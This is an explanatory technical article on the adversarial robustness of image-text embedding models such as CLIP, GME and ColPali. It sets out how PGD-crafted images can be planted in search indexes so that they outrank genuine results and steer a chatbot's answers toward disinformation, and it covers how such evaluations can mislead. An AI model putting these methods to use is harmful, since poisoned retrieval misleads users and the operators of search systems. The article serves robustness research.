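# Adversarial robustness of image-text embedding models compared with CLIP

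## How image-text embedding models work and how an image can mislead them

An image-text embedding model, or embedder, turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images and texts that belong together get similar embeddings, so a computer can search a photo collection or an archive of scanned pages by comparing embeddings. The best-known embedder is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 and which is still widely used. *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) reports 7.2 million downloads of one version in the month to 16 October 2025. Many newer embedders start from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input, and some specialise in document pages.

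All of these models compute image embeddings from pixel values, so someone who knows how the embedding depends on the pixels can change an image slightly and make it match an unrelated text. A search system then returns the altered image to people who searched for something else, and if a chatbot answers from the search results, the image can affect its answer too. Newer embedding models search better than CLIP, but they do not necessarily resist this kind of tampering better.

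### Embeddings and search by similarity

An embedding is a vector, typically with several hundred to a few thousand components. The usual measure of how well two embeddings match is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Most embedders scale their vectors to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

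Search happens in two stages. The operator first computes an embedding for every image in the collection and stores them all in an index. When a query arrives, the system computes its embedding and returns the images with the *k* nearest stored embeddings. This helps an attacker, because an altered image only has to enter the index once to be compared with every later query, and the attacker doesn't need to alter any queries. Ranking depends only on relative scores, so an image comes first if it scores higher than the other images in the collection, even if all the scores are low.

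### CLIP and SigLIP

CLIP is a contrastive encoder. It has one network for images and another for text, and its developers trained the two together to bring matching pairs close and push other pairs apart. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet and fed them to the networks in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch, each image has one right text and 32,767 wrong ones. If $x_i$ is the embedding of image *i*, $y_i$ that of its text (both of length 1), and *N* the number of pairs in the batch, the loss is

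$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first term is small when image *i* matches its own text better than the other texts in the batch, and the second is small when text *i* matches its own image better than the other images. The scale *t*, which is learned along with the networks, sets how much a difference in cosine affects the loss. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. At that cap, a text whose cosine is 0.05 higher gets about 148 times the weight ($e^{5}$), so training can make the loss small without pushing right and wrong texts far apart.

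The same model can classify images without further training, which Radford and colleagues call zero-shot classification. A user writes a name or description for each class, computes the text embeddings, and assigns each image to the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

SigLIP, a later contrastive encoder from Google DeepMind, keeps the two networks and changes the loss. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every pairing of an image with a text as its own yes-or-no question:

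$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other. In CLIP's loss the penalty on a pair depends on all the other pairs in the batch, through the sums in the denominators. In SigLIP's it depends on that pair alone. Since nearly all pairings in a batch are wrong, Zhai and colleagues added the learned bias *b*, which starts at −10 so that the initial answer to almost every question is no. (Their displayed formula has the opposite sign on *b*; their pseudocode has the sign used here, as does *BiCLIP* (2026), a later paper on adapting such models.)

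SigLIP's loss outperformed CLIP's at batch sizes below about 16,000, but the advantage shrank as batches grew. Its main benefit is that training needs fewer computing resources. In a search system, SigLIP works just as CLIP does. *BiCLIP* notes that SigLIP also has CLIP's modality gap, the tendency of images and texts to occupy separate regions of the embedding space.

### Single-vector embedders built from a VLM

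A vision-language model (VLM) typically has three parts: a vision encoder that divides the image into small patches and computes a vector for each, a connector that converts those vectors into the format of word embeddings, and a language model that processes them together with any text. A VLM is originally trained to generate text, so using it as an embedder requires a rule for extracting a vector from the model, and further training.

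GME, from Alibaba and academic partners, is built on the Qwen2-VL family of models. Its embedding is the language model's final internal state at the last token (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *GME*). Images, texts and combinations of the two go through the same network, so GME, unlike CLIP, has no separate text encoder. Its training loss, InfoNCE, has the same form as the first half of CLIP's. It trains the model to match a query more closely to its right answer than to a set of wrong ones. The developers first trained with random wrong answers, then used the resulting model to find wrong answers that it ranked highly, and trained again on those.

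Document Screenshot Embedding (DSE), described in *Unifying Multimodal Retrieval via Document Screenshot Embedding* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2024), applies much the same method to pages. It starts from Microsoft's Phi-3-vision and uses the state at the end-of-sequence token as the embedding. Each position in this language model attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the last position can draw on the whole page. The same language model encodes queries and pages, and the score is again the cosine.

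DSE differs from CLIP largely in how finely it resolves the page. The CLIP image encoder that Ma and colleagues tried reduces a page to 336 × 336 pixels and 576 patches, too few for small print. DSE enlarges the page to 1344 × 1344 pixels, cuts it into 16 tiles, and adds a reduced view of the whole page. It then merges the patches in groups of four and passes 2,448 vectors to the language model. On a collection of about 50,000 presentation slides, DSE had an nDCG score of 75.3, compared with 61.7 for a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same task. nDCG, which runs here from 0 to 100, is higher when a system places relevant items nearer the top.

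DSE still relies partly on CLIP, because Phi-3-vision's image encoder is a CLIP encoder. The pixels pass through this contrastively trained network before they reach the language model. An attacker who can mislead the encoder can therefore alter what the language model receives, although the language model may still weaken or redirect the effect.

### Multi-vector document embedders and MaxSim

Unlike GME and DSE, which compress a page into one vector, ColPali keeps many. The model, introduced in *ColPali* (2024), builds on PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter VLM whose vision encoder comes from SigLIP. A small added layer reduces the language model's output at every position to 128 numbers. This produces 1,031 vectors per page, each of length 1, according to *Generative Late-Interaction Embeddings for Visual Document Retrieval* (2026). A query likewise gets one vector per token (a word or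 part of a word).

Cosine similarity compares two vectors, so a comparison between two sets of vectors needs another score. ColPali's is MaxSim, also known as late interaction. For query vectors $q_1,\dots,q_m$ and page vectors $d_1,\dots,d_n$,

$$\text{MaxSim}(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{1\le j\le n}\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

The model matches each query token to the most similar part of the page, then adds up these similarities to get the page's score. Some later models divide the sum by the number of query tokens, which leaves the ranking for a given query unchanged.

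Take two query tokens, $q_1=(1,0)$ and $q_2=(0,1)$, and a page with three vectors, $d_1=(0.8,\,0.6)$, $d_2=(0.28,\,0.96)$ and $d_3=(-0.6,\,0.8)$. The dot products are:

| | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $d_3$ | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | 0.80 | 0.28 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| $q_2$ | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The page scores 0.80 + 0.96 = 1.76, out of a possible 2. The vector $d_3$ contributes nothing. If an attacker alters the patch behind $d_3$ so that the vector becomes (1, 0), the first token's best match rises to 1 and the page's score rises to 1.96, even though the other two vectors haven't changed. If the attacker had instead changed $d_3$ to (−1, 0), the score would have stayed at 1.76. In a real VLM, attention mixes information across the page, so a change to one patch can shift all the vectors.

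ColPali is trained to minimise $\log(1+e^{s^{-}-s^{+}})$, where $s^{+}$ is the score of the right page and $s^{-}$ is the highest score among the wrong pages in the batch. To find out what the multiple vectors contribute, Qiao, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction*, trained ColPali and a single-vector version on the same data with the same settings. The single-vector version scored 27.1 points lower on ViDoRe, the page-retrieval benchmark released with ColPali. With Qwen2-VL as the starting model, the gap was 25.2 points. But DSE, another single-vector model, reached 85.5 in their tests when based on Qwen2-VL, against 88.0 for the ColPali recipe on that backbone, so one vector need not be that much worse. The single-vector version seems to have scored lower because the training recipe suits multi-vector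 scoring, so a difference between CLIP and ColPali may not be the effect of MaxSim alone.

### Which embedders lead in late 2026

Single-vector models lead in general multimodal search. MMEB-V2 is a collection of 78 datasets of images, videos and documents. Its leader in August 2026 was the nine-billion-parameter version of WeMM-Embedding, from the developers of WeChat. According to the model's technical report, *WeMM-Embedding* (2026), this version scored 80.6, and even the two-billion-parameter version scored 77.9, slightly ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. In November, *See the Answer, Learn to Embed* (2026), which introduces a competing training method, still listed 80.6 as a reference score for larger models.

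The ranking changes on document pages. The scores below are for ViDoRe V3, a harder, multilingual successor to the original benchmark, and come from *EVIE* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

| Embedder | Design | Vectors per page | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIE-8B | multi-vector | up to 1,024 | 66.75 |
| webAI-ColVec1.1-8b | multi-vector | up to 1,792 | 65.32 |
| Nemotron ColEmbed V2, 8B | multi-vector | up to 2,304 | 63.54 |
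| WeMM-Embedding-9B | single-vector | 1 | 57.42 |
| jina-embeddings-v4 | offers both: multi-vector output | many | 56.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | single-vector | 1 | 52.89 |
| jina-embeddings-v4 | offers both: single-vector output | 1 | 49.61 |

EVIE is Wang and colleagues' own model. They measured WeMM themselves and took the scores for the other outside models from official model cards and result releases, so small differences deserve little weight. The gap between the two designs is large enough to matter, and it appears even within a single model, since jina-embeddings-v4 gains more than seven points when it keeps many vectors.

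Late interaction takes more storage because it keeps many vectors per page instead of one. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026), IBM's report on a model that produces both kinds of output in one pass, puts a page's many vectors at about 100 times the size of its single vector. Most of the 20 open retrievers in IBM's comparison still use late interaction. IBM recommends a hybrid in which the single vector picks a shortlist and the many vectors re-rank it. In such a system, an adversarial image would have to score well at both stages, because only shortlisted pages are re-ranked.

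### Adversarial images and the attacker's access

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. To keep the alteration inconspicuous, researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. If *x* is the original image and *x′* the altered one, then

$$|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every pixel value } i$$

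A common budget is 8/255. Image files usually store brightness in each colour on a scale from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

Such small changes can matter because an image has so many pixel values, 338,688 in a 336 × 336 colour image. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the similarity score with respect to pixel value *i*, or how fast the score rises as that value rises. For small changes, the score moves by roughly the sum of each change times its slope. The attacker therefore raises the score most by moving every value the full ε in the direction that increases it, for a gain of about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. If the slopes had an average size of only 0.00001 (an invented figure, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1), a budget of 8/255 would add about 0.11 to the cosine. When competing images have similar scores, that can be enough to move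 the altered image above them. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its effects on the score mostly cancel.

Computing the slopes requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access. This is a realistic assumption for many embedders, since the developers of CLIP, GME and ColPali all published their weights. It also covers an insider at a company with a private model. A black-box attacker lacks the weights of the target, and Shereen and colleagues try three ways around that:

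- asking an image generator, such as GPT-5, to draw an image that should match the query, which involves no slopes at all;
- building the adversarial image against a different model and hoping that it transfers to the target;
- building it against several models at once, to improve the odds that it transfers or that the target is among them.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Shereen and colleagues adapt from 2017 work by Madry and colleagues. The slopes change as the image changes, so one big step along them would soon go astray. PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes each time. The attacker writes down a loss *L* that falls as the goal comes nearer, for instance the negative of the similarity to a chosen text, and repeats

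$$x^{(s+1)}=\Pi\!\left(x^{(s)}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(s)})\big)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then resets any value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Each value must stay within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255.

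This example shows the third step of an attack on four pixel values, with ε = 8 and α = 3. The slopes measure how the similarity changes with each pixel value, and the attacker wants to increase the similarity.

| Original | After two steps | Slope of similarity | After adding or subtracting 3 | Permitted range | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 126 | +0.40 | 129 | 112 to 128 | 128 |
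| 64 | 64 | −0.02 | 61 | 56 to 72 | 61 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.15 | −2 | 0 to 15 | 0 |
| 200 | 194 | +0.003 | 197 | 192 to 208 | 197 |

The first value reaches the limit set by the budget, and the third can't go below black. The fourth decreased in the first two steps but now increases, because the changes to the other values have altered its slope. It moves as far as the first value would have moved without the limit, although its slope is more than a hundred times smaller.

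Shereen and colleagues run 250 such steps with a budget of 8/255. Unlike the formula above, their printed formula clips each step instead of the total change. As written, it would let a pixel value drift by as much as 105 levels over the whole run, so their code presumably applies the usual projection. The printed formula also adds the gradient's sign to the image, even though the aim is to lower the loss.

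PGD works on every design described so far. Training an embedder requires gradients of the score with respect to the weights, and the same method can compute gradients with respect to the pixels. MaxSim is also differentiable, and *ColPali* relies on this. Its gradients pass only through the page vector that currently best matches each query token, so an attack on ColPali targets a few vectors at a time, while an attack on CLIP targets one.

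### What the attacker wants the image to do

An attacker's simplest goal is to change how an image is classified. To make CLIP misclassify a photograph of a cat in the zero-shot set-up, the attacker must alter it so that the text for a wrong class scores higher than the text for "cat". This can be any wrong class, unless the attacker wants a particular one. Other images in the collection don't affect the result, because CLIP scores the class texts against this image alone.

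Search reverses the contest: the query is fixed and the images compete. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the altered image among the top *k* results for one chosen text or a small group of queries. It must therefore outscore all but *k* − 1 of the other images, possibly including one that really answers the query. The better an embedder scores that genuine answer, the higher the bar, so the same altered image can succeed in one collection and fail in another. Shereen and colleagues add a second requirement, that the image should stay out of the results for other queries, where it might attract notice. Their retrieval loss combines the two:

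$$L_R=\sum_{q\in Q^-}S(q,x')-\sum_{q\in Q^+}S(q,x')$$

Here *S* is the embedder's score (cosine or MaxSim), $Q^+$ is the set of targeted queries, and $Q^-$ is the set of all other queries. In this scenario, the attacker aims to spread disinformation on a particular topic by getting a chatbot to retrieve the planted page and repeat the answer built into it.

A universal attack targets every query, including those the attacker has never seen, so $Q^-$ is empty and only the second sum remains. Shereen and colleagues optimise the image on 80% of a dataset's queries and test it on the remaining 20%. An image that also works on those queries can displace the genuine results for any query, effectively shutting down the search system. This is hard to achieve against a single-vector embedder, because the image's embedding must lie closer to each query than that query's own best page does. Making CLIP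 misclassify a cat photograph as a dog doesn't require this, so a high rate of changed classifications is weak evidence that the same model would be vulnerable to a universal attack.

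## How robustness is measured and what can distort a comparison

A robustness score depends on the attack and the test set as well as the model. One embedding model can score better than another because it is more resistant to tampering, but also because the attack was poorly suited to it, it was tested on a larger collection, or the researchers counted success differently.

### Accuracy under attack

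Researchers usually measure robustness in classification by accuracy under attack, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. They report it next to clean accuracy, the same share for unaltered images. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that plain CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, falls from 85.08% to 0.00% under ten PGD steps with a budget of 4/255.

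Accuracy under untargeted attack counts all errors equally. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may mean little. The measure also doesn't show whether the attacker could have forced a particular wrong class. If two models both score 0%, it doesn't show which one failed at a smaller perturbation budget.

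### Attack success and recall in search

For retrieval, the attack success rate at *k* is the share of targeted queries for which the altered image *x′* appears among the top *k* results:

$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{rank}_q(x')\le k\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) call the same measure success@k. They sometimes plant 10 or 100 images and count a query as a success if any of them appears, so the rate can rise without any single image becoming more effective.

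Other papers define attack success rate differently. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), it is the share of originally correct matches that no longer rank in the top *k*. A larger *k* makes it harder to push the correct match out of the results but easier to get an image into them, so the two versions of the measure move in opposite directions as *k* increases. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) recommends reporting the second version at ranks 1, 5 and 10, because a correct match that has lost first place may only have slipped to second or third.

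The change in recall is closer to what users notice. Recall at *k* is the share of queries for which a relevant image appears in the top *k*, and researchers measure it before and after the attack. A single planted image can push at most one other image out of the top *k*, so recall may barely change even when the attack succeeds. When Shereen and colleagues ran their universal attack on CLIP, the planted image reached the top five for almost every query, yet recall at 5 fell by only 0.01, from 0.44. Recall also can't fall by more than its starting value, so a poor retriever can show only a small drop.

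### Similarity to the target embedding

Researchers can also leave out the ranking and measure how closely an attack has aligned the altered image's embedding with the target's, using the cosine between them. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes attacks that align an image's embedding with an unrelated concept. Unlike a success rate, the cosine distinguishes an attack that nearly succeeded from one that failed completely.

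It doesn't show whether the image would appear in the results. A cosine of 0.35 may win in an embedder that gives true matches 0.30 and lose badly in one that gives them 0.70. MaxSim totals also grow with the number of query tokens, so they are not on the same scale as a cosine. The margin avoids part of this problem:

$$m_k(q)=S(q,x')-s_k(q)$$

Here $s_k(q)$ is the *k*-th highest score among the other images in the collection. The altered image is in the top *k* when the margin is positive.

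### Experimental choices that change the result

**Budget.** Shereen and colleagues chose a budget of 8/255, the most that each pixel value may change, after trying several on a system that used CLIP. The attack on that system became almost perfect at 8/255. Testing other embedders at this budget shows whether they fail where CLIP fails, but not whether they would fail at a slightly larger one. The same budget also gives an attacker more freedom on a larger image, because an image of 1344 × 1344 pixels has 16 times as many values to change as one of 336 × 336. Zhuang and colleagues limit the share of the gradient used at each step, or confine the changes to a border around the page, but don't cap the change to each pixel value. Their success rates are therefore not comparable with rates at 8/255.

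**Steps and starting points.** Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) report in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that white-box attacks on image classifiers with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. The 250 steps that Shereen and colleagues use may therefore be enough for one embedder and too few for another. It also helps to start the attack from several random points within the budget and keep the best result. Shereen and colleagues instead repeat each attack on five different images and average the results, which tests whether the choice of image matters but not whether PGD got stuck on any one of them.

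The attack tries to manipulate retrieval and, with half the weight, to control the chatbot's answer. Both goals share the same pixel budget, so an attack on retrieval alone might succeed more often.

**Cutoff and collection size.** Against DSE, one image from Zhuang and colleagues reached first place for 11.8% of unseen queries and the top 100 for 70.0%. Collection size matters as much as the cutoff. If one page in a thousand outscores the altered image, about one page ranks above it in a collection of 1,000 pages, the size of one that Shereen and colleagues used. About 1,200 pages rank above it in Zhuang and colleagues' main collection of 1.2 million. *Vis-Poison* (2026), which tests local edits to images that a captioning model then describes, found that retrieval success fell as the collection grew, but was still between 57.2% and 79.8% with 30,000 images from the COCO dataset.

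An attack gets harder with each query the image must match, because one image embedding can't be close to text embeddings that point in different directions. If two query embeddings are at right angles, no image embedding can have a cosine similarity above 0.71 with both. Results also depend on whether the attacker used the test queries to build the image. Zhuang and colleagues found that fooling ColPali took smaller image changes than fooling DSE when the attacker knew the queries, but that ColPali was more robust on new queries.

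**The score.** An attack can raise a quantity other than the score the retriever uses to rank pages. In the earlier MaxSim example, the page vectors were (0.8, 0.6), (0.28, 0.96) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the page scored 1.76. If an attacker maximises the average match instead of the best one and moves the third vector to (0.71, 0.71), the sum of the two tokens' average matches rises from 0.95 to 1.35. The MaxSim score stays at 1.76 because the new vector is neither token's best match. Someone who ran only this attack would conclude that the retriever was robust. Shereen and colleagues avoid this problem by optimising each retriever's own score.

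### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

One successful adversarial image proves that a model is vulnerable, but proving robustness requires ruling out every such image within the perturbation budget. A measured success rate is therefore a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) explains that an attack fails either because the model is robust or because the attack was too weak to find the adversarial images that exist.

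PGD is weak when gradients are unreliable, a problem known as gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes: operations with no useful slope, such as rounding; random choices in the model, which make each gradient reflect only one draw; and very long computations, in which gradients can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on such effects. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

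Those were defences, while GME and ColPali were built for search. But masking can also arise by accident, and MaxSim is a reason to check for it. Its gradient passes only through the page vector that best matches each query token. Once that vector's match can't improve further within the budget, the optimiser may stall, even if the second-best vector could have scored higher.

A defence for image classifiers shows how large the effect of such a scoring rule can be. "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines class scores from several layers of a network with a rule called CrossMax, which normalises the scores and takes the third-highest for each class. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it with a budget of 8/255:

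| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack, a standard package | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, built on a version that averages the scores | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Also averaging gradients over the model's randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Also more steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with an average while building the adversarial images, then testing them on the real model. Averaging worked well here even though it was a poor goal in the MaxSim example, so an evaluator should try smoother substitutes for MaxSim but judge the resulting images by the retriever's real score.

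Errors can also make an attack look stronger than it is. An earlier version of the same evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and measured each attack's budget from the previous attack's output, which allowed changes ten times too large. The researchers now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

### Checks on the strength of an attack

Carlini and colleagues list symptoms of a weak or faulty attack. The main checks compare attacks whose order of strength is known in advance:

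| Check | Result to expect from a sound attack |
|---|---|
| Raise the budget, finally without limit | Success rises and reaches 100% |
| Double the number of steps | Success stays about the same |
| Start from ten or more random points | Results barely change |
| Compare with a single-step attack | Many steps work better |
| Try attacks that don't use gradients | They succeed less often |
| Try images built against a similar model | They succeed less often |
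| Try thousands of random changes within the budget | They find nothing that PGD missed |

The first check needs care in retrieval. With no limit on pixel changes, a targeted attack can always do well, since the attacker could submit a copy of the page that ranks first. A universal attack may fail even then, because there may be no image that matches every query. A better test would search directly for a vector, rather than an image, that outranks the genuine pages. If no such vector exists, the arrangement of the embeddings protects the model. If one exists but PGD can't find an image that produces it, either the encoder is robust or the attack is too weak.

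The comparison with gradient-free attacks can also mislead. In Shereen and colleagues' single-query test, images drawn by Google's Gemini always ranked first in GME, while images from the white-box attack did so in only 60% to 80% of runs. The white-box attack's lower success rate would normally suggest misleading gradients. However, Gemini had no pixel budget and could write readable text into its images, so the two attacks weren't equally constrained.

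Zimmermann and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which the evaluator plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it. They replace only the network's last layer, using a yes-no classifier trained to separate images well inside the budget from images at its edge, so that every original image has a known adversarial version. An attack that can't find one is too weak to support any claim about the original model. The evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. A similar test for an embedder could alter an image within the budget, take the resulting embedding as the target, and check whether PGD can reach it from the original image.

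Passing checks for gradient obfuscation doesn't prove that a model is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to the common practice of treating five warning signs of obfuscation as a sufficient test. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own list mechanically and put the most emphasis on attacks adapted to the particular model.

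A fair comparison between models needs attacks adapted to each one. *HV-Attack* (2025) tested two attacks on a CLIP retriever before and after fine-tuning, using the top five results. An existing attack succeeded 74.77% of the time on the original model and 23.73% on the fine-tuned version, which makes fine-tuning look like strong protection. The paper's new attack succeeded 72.32% of the time on the original and 57.38% on the fine-tuned version. The two attacks were about equally strong on the original model, but only the new one showed how vulnerable the fine-tuned version still was. To avoid this problem, Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks case by case, so that a model counts as robust in a given case only if every attack fails.

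### No successes in 20 queries

Even a strong attack gives an uncertain result when there are few test queries. One of Shereen and colleagues' two datasets has 100 queries, of which they hold back 20 to test the universal attack. Suppose the image reaches first place for none of them, as happened with ColPali and GME. If the true success rate is *p* and the queries are independent, the chance of no successes in 20 is $(1-p)^{20}$. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit satisfies

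$$(1-p)^{20}=0.025,\qquad p=1-0.025^{1/20}\approx 0.168$$

The result is therefore compatible with an image that ranks first for up to about 17% of queries. It takes 72 queries without a success to bring this upper limit below 5%, and 368 to bring it below 1%. With no successes in the 3,610 test queries that Zhuang and colleagues use, the limit would be about 0.1%.

Repeating the attack on five images gives 100 trials, which would lower the limit to 3.6% if they were independent. But each repeat uses the same 20 queries, so the repeats provide little evidence about other queries. The single-query test is even less precise because it has only five runs per combination of models. Its success rate can change only in steps of 20 points, and three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. All these intervals account only for sampling error, not for the possibility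 that a better attack would succeed more often.

### Clean retrieval quality and attack success

A retriever that gives true matches low scores is easier to outrank. In this invented example, the same budget raises an unrelated image's cosine by the same amount in two retrievers:

| | Retriever A | Retriever B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the true match | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Unrelated image before the attack | 0.20 | 0.20 |
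| Gain from the attack | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated image after the attack | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Higher-ranked image | altered image | true match |

The attack succeeds on A but fails on B, although the pixel changes affect both scores equally. To succeed on B, the attacker would have to raise the score by more than 0.40. If the score rose in proportion to the budget, that would take a budget of over 21/255 instead of 8/255.

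The attacker's success depends on the gap between the unrelated image's score and that of its best competitor, relative to the gain that the budget allows. Low scores alone don't help the attacker. If A halved all of B's scores, it would also halve the attacker's gain, and the ranking would stay the same. Recall is only a rough guide to the gap, since a retriever can also give a high score to a wrong page.

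*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes an attack on captions instead of pixels. The attacker added a few tokens to a caption so that a CLIP-type model would retrieve it for a given image. Two tokens were enough to reach the top five in 40% of cases, and five tokens always succeeded. The paper suggests the low similarity between images and their correct captions as a likely cause.

The same difficulty affects any comparison of CLIP with newer embedders. On Shereen and colleagues' main dataset, clean recall at 1 is 0.21 for CLIP, 0.58 for GME and 0.67 for ColPali, so CLIP may be easier to attack partly because it is worse at finding pages. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing the models only on queries that all of them answer correctly, reporting the margin before and after the attack, or measuring the smallest budget that succeeds for each query.

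Protection that comes from better retrieval is still useful to someone running a search system, but it weakens when no page in the collection answers a query well.

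## Attacks on CLIP and other contrastive encoders

An attacker who has the weights of a CLIP-type encoder can make an image match almost any text. It is harder to make one image match many texts at once, or texts the attacker hasn't seen. Much of the evidence comes from ImageBind, a 2023 model from Meta that places images, text, sound and three other kinds of input in one embedding space. Meta started with a copy of CLIP's image encoder and trained the model contrastively, so results on ImageBind are a good guide to CLIP.

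### Matching an image to one chosen text

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, altered images so that they looked the same to people but had embeddings close to an input of the attacker's choice. The attack is ordinary PGD with the loss

$$L(x')=1-\cos\big(f(x'),\,g(y)\big)$$

where $f(x')$ is the embedding of the altered image and $g(y)$ that of the chosen text. They took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard classification dataset, gave each a random target label, and ran 7,500 steps per image. They tested ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which adds sound to a smaller version of CLIP. An attack succeeded if zero-shot classification returned the target label.

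| Image and label compared | ImageBind: share classified as that label | ImageBind: mean cosine | AudioCLIP: share classified as that label | AudioCLIP: mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image, true label | 67% | 0.29 | 27% | 0.14 |
| Unaltered image, target label | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| Altered by up to 1/255, target label | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| Altered by up to 4/255, target label | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
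| Altered by up to 16/255, target label | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |

The attack nearly always succeeded with a budget of 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. The cosine similarities matter more for search. In ImageBind, a genuine photograph has a cosine similarity of only 0.29 with its own label, so even the weakest attack produced an image with about twice that similarity to a false label. Low scores for true matches don't fully explain the attack's success, though, because at 4/255 it would have succeeded even if true matches had scored 0.8.

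The attack also works on sound. When only small changes to the recording were allowed, 99% of altered clips retrieved the attacker's chosen caption in ImageBind, even though the model was never trained on pairs of sound and text.

An attack on the embeddings can affect any system that uses them, including systems the attacker knows nothing about. BindDiffusion, for example, generates pictures from ImageBind embeddings. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues gave it embeddings of altered photographs, an image classifier found the attacker's target in 64% of the generated pictures. With unaltered photographs, it found the correct object in only 42%.

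Compressing the images as JPEGs before computing their embeddings cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. But when the attack included an approximation of JPEG compression in its gradient calculation, it succeeded despite the compression in 88% of cases on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP. The images from this JPEG-resistant attack were also harder to detect by comparing an image's embedding with those of slightly blurred, rotated or recoloured copies. The average cosine between an image and its copies was 0.88 for clean images, 0.37 for the original attack and 0.78 for the JPEG-resistant one, whose range overlapped with that of clean images.

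Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, use a generative model to reconstruct each image several times, then take a consensus of the results. This cut the attack's success on ImageBind to nearly zero. The JPEG result is a reason to test such defences against attacks designed to account for the reconstruction.

### Why success in image generation says little about search

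CrossFire, an attack introduced by Dou, Hu and colleagues in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (2024), turns the attacker's chosen text into a picture with an image generator, then uses PGD to bring the altered image's embedding close to that picture's rather than the text's. When ImageNet photographs were altered with a budget of 16/255, BindDiffusion produced the attacker's subject in 98% of cases, compared with 51% for the direct attack of Zhang, Jha and colleagues. The main test used a single target, "A huge tiger", and counted a success when a classifier picked "A tiger" from a list of ten animals. CrossFire's success rate fell to 56% when the target combined a dog and a ball.

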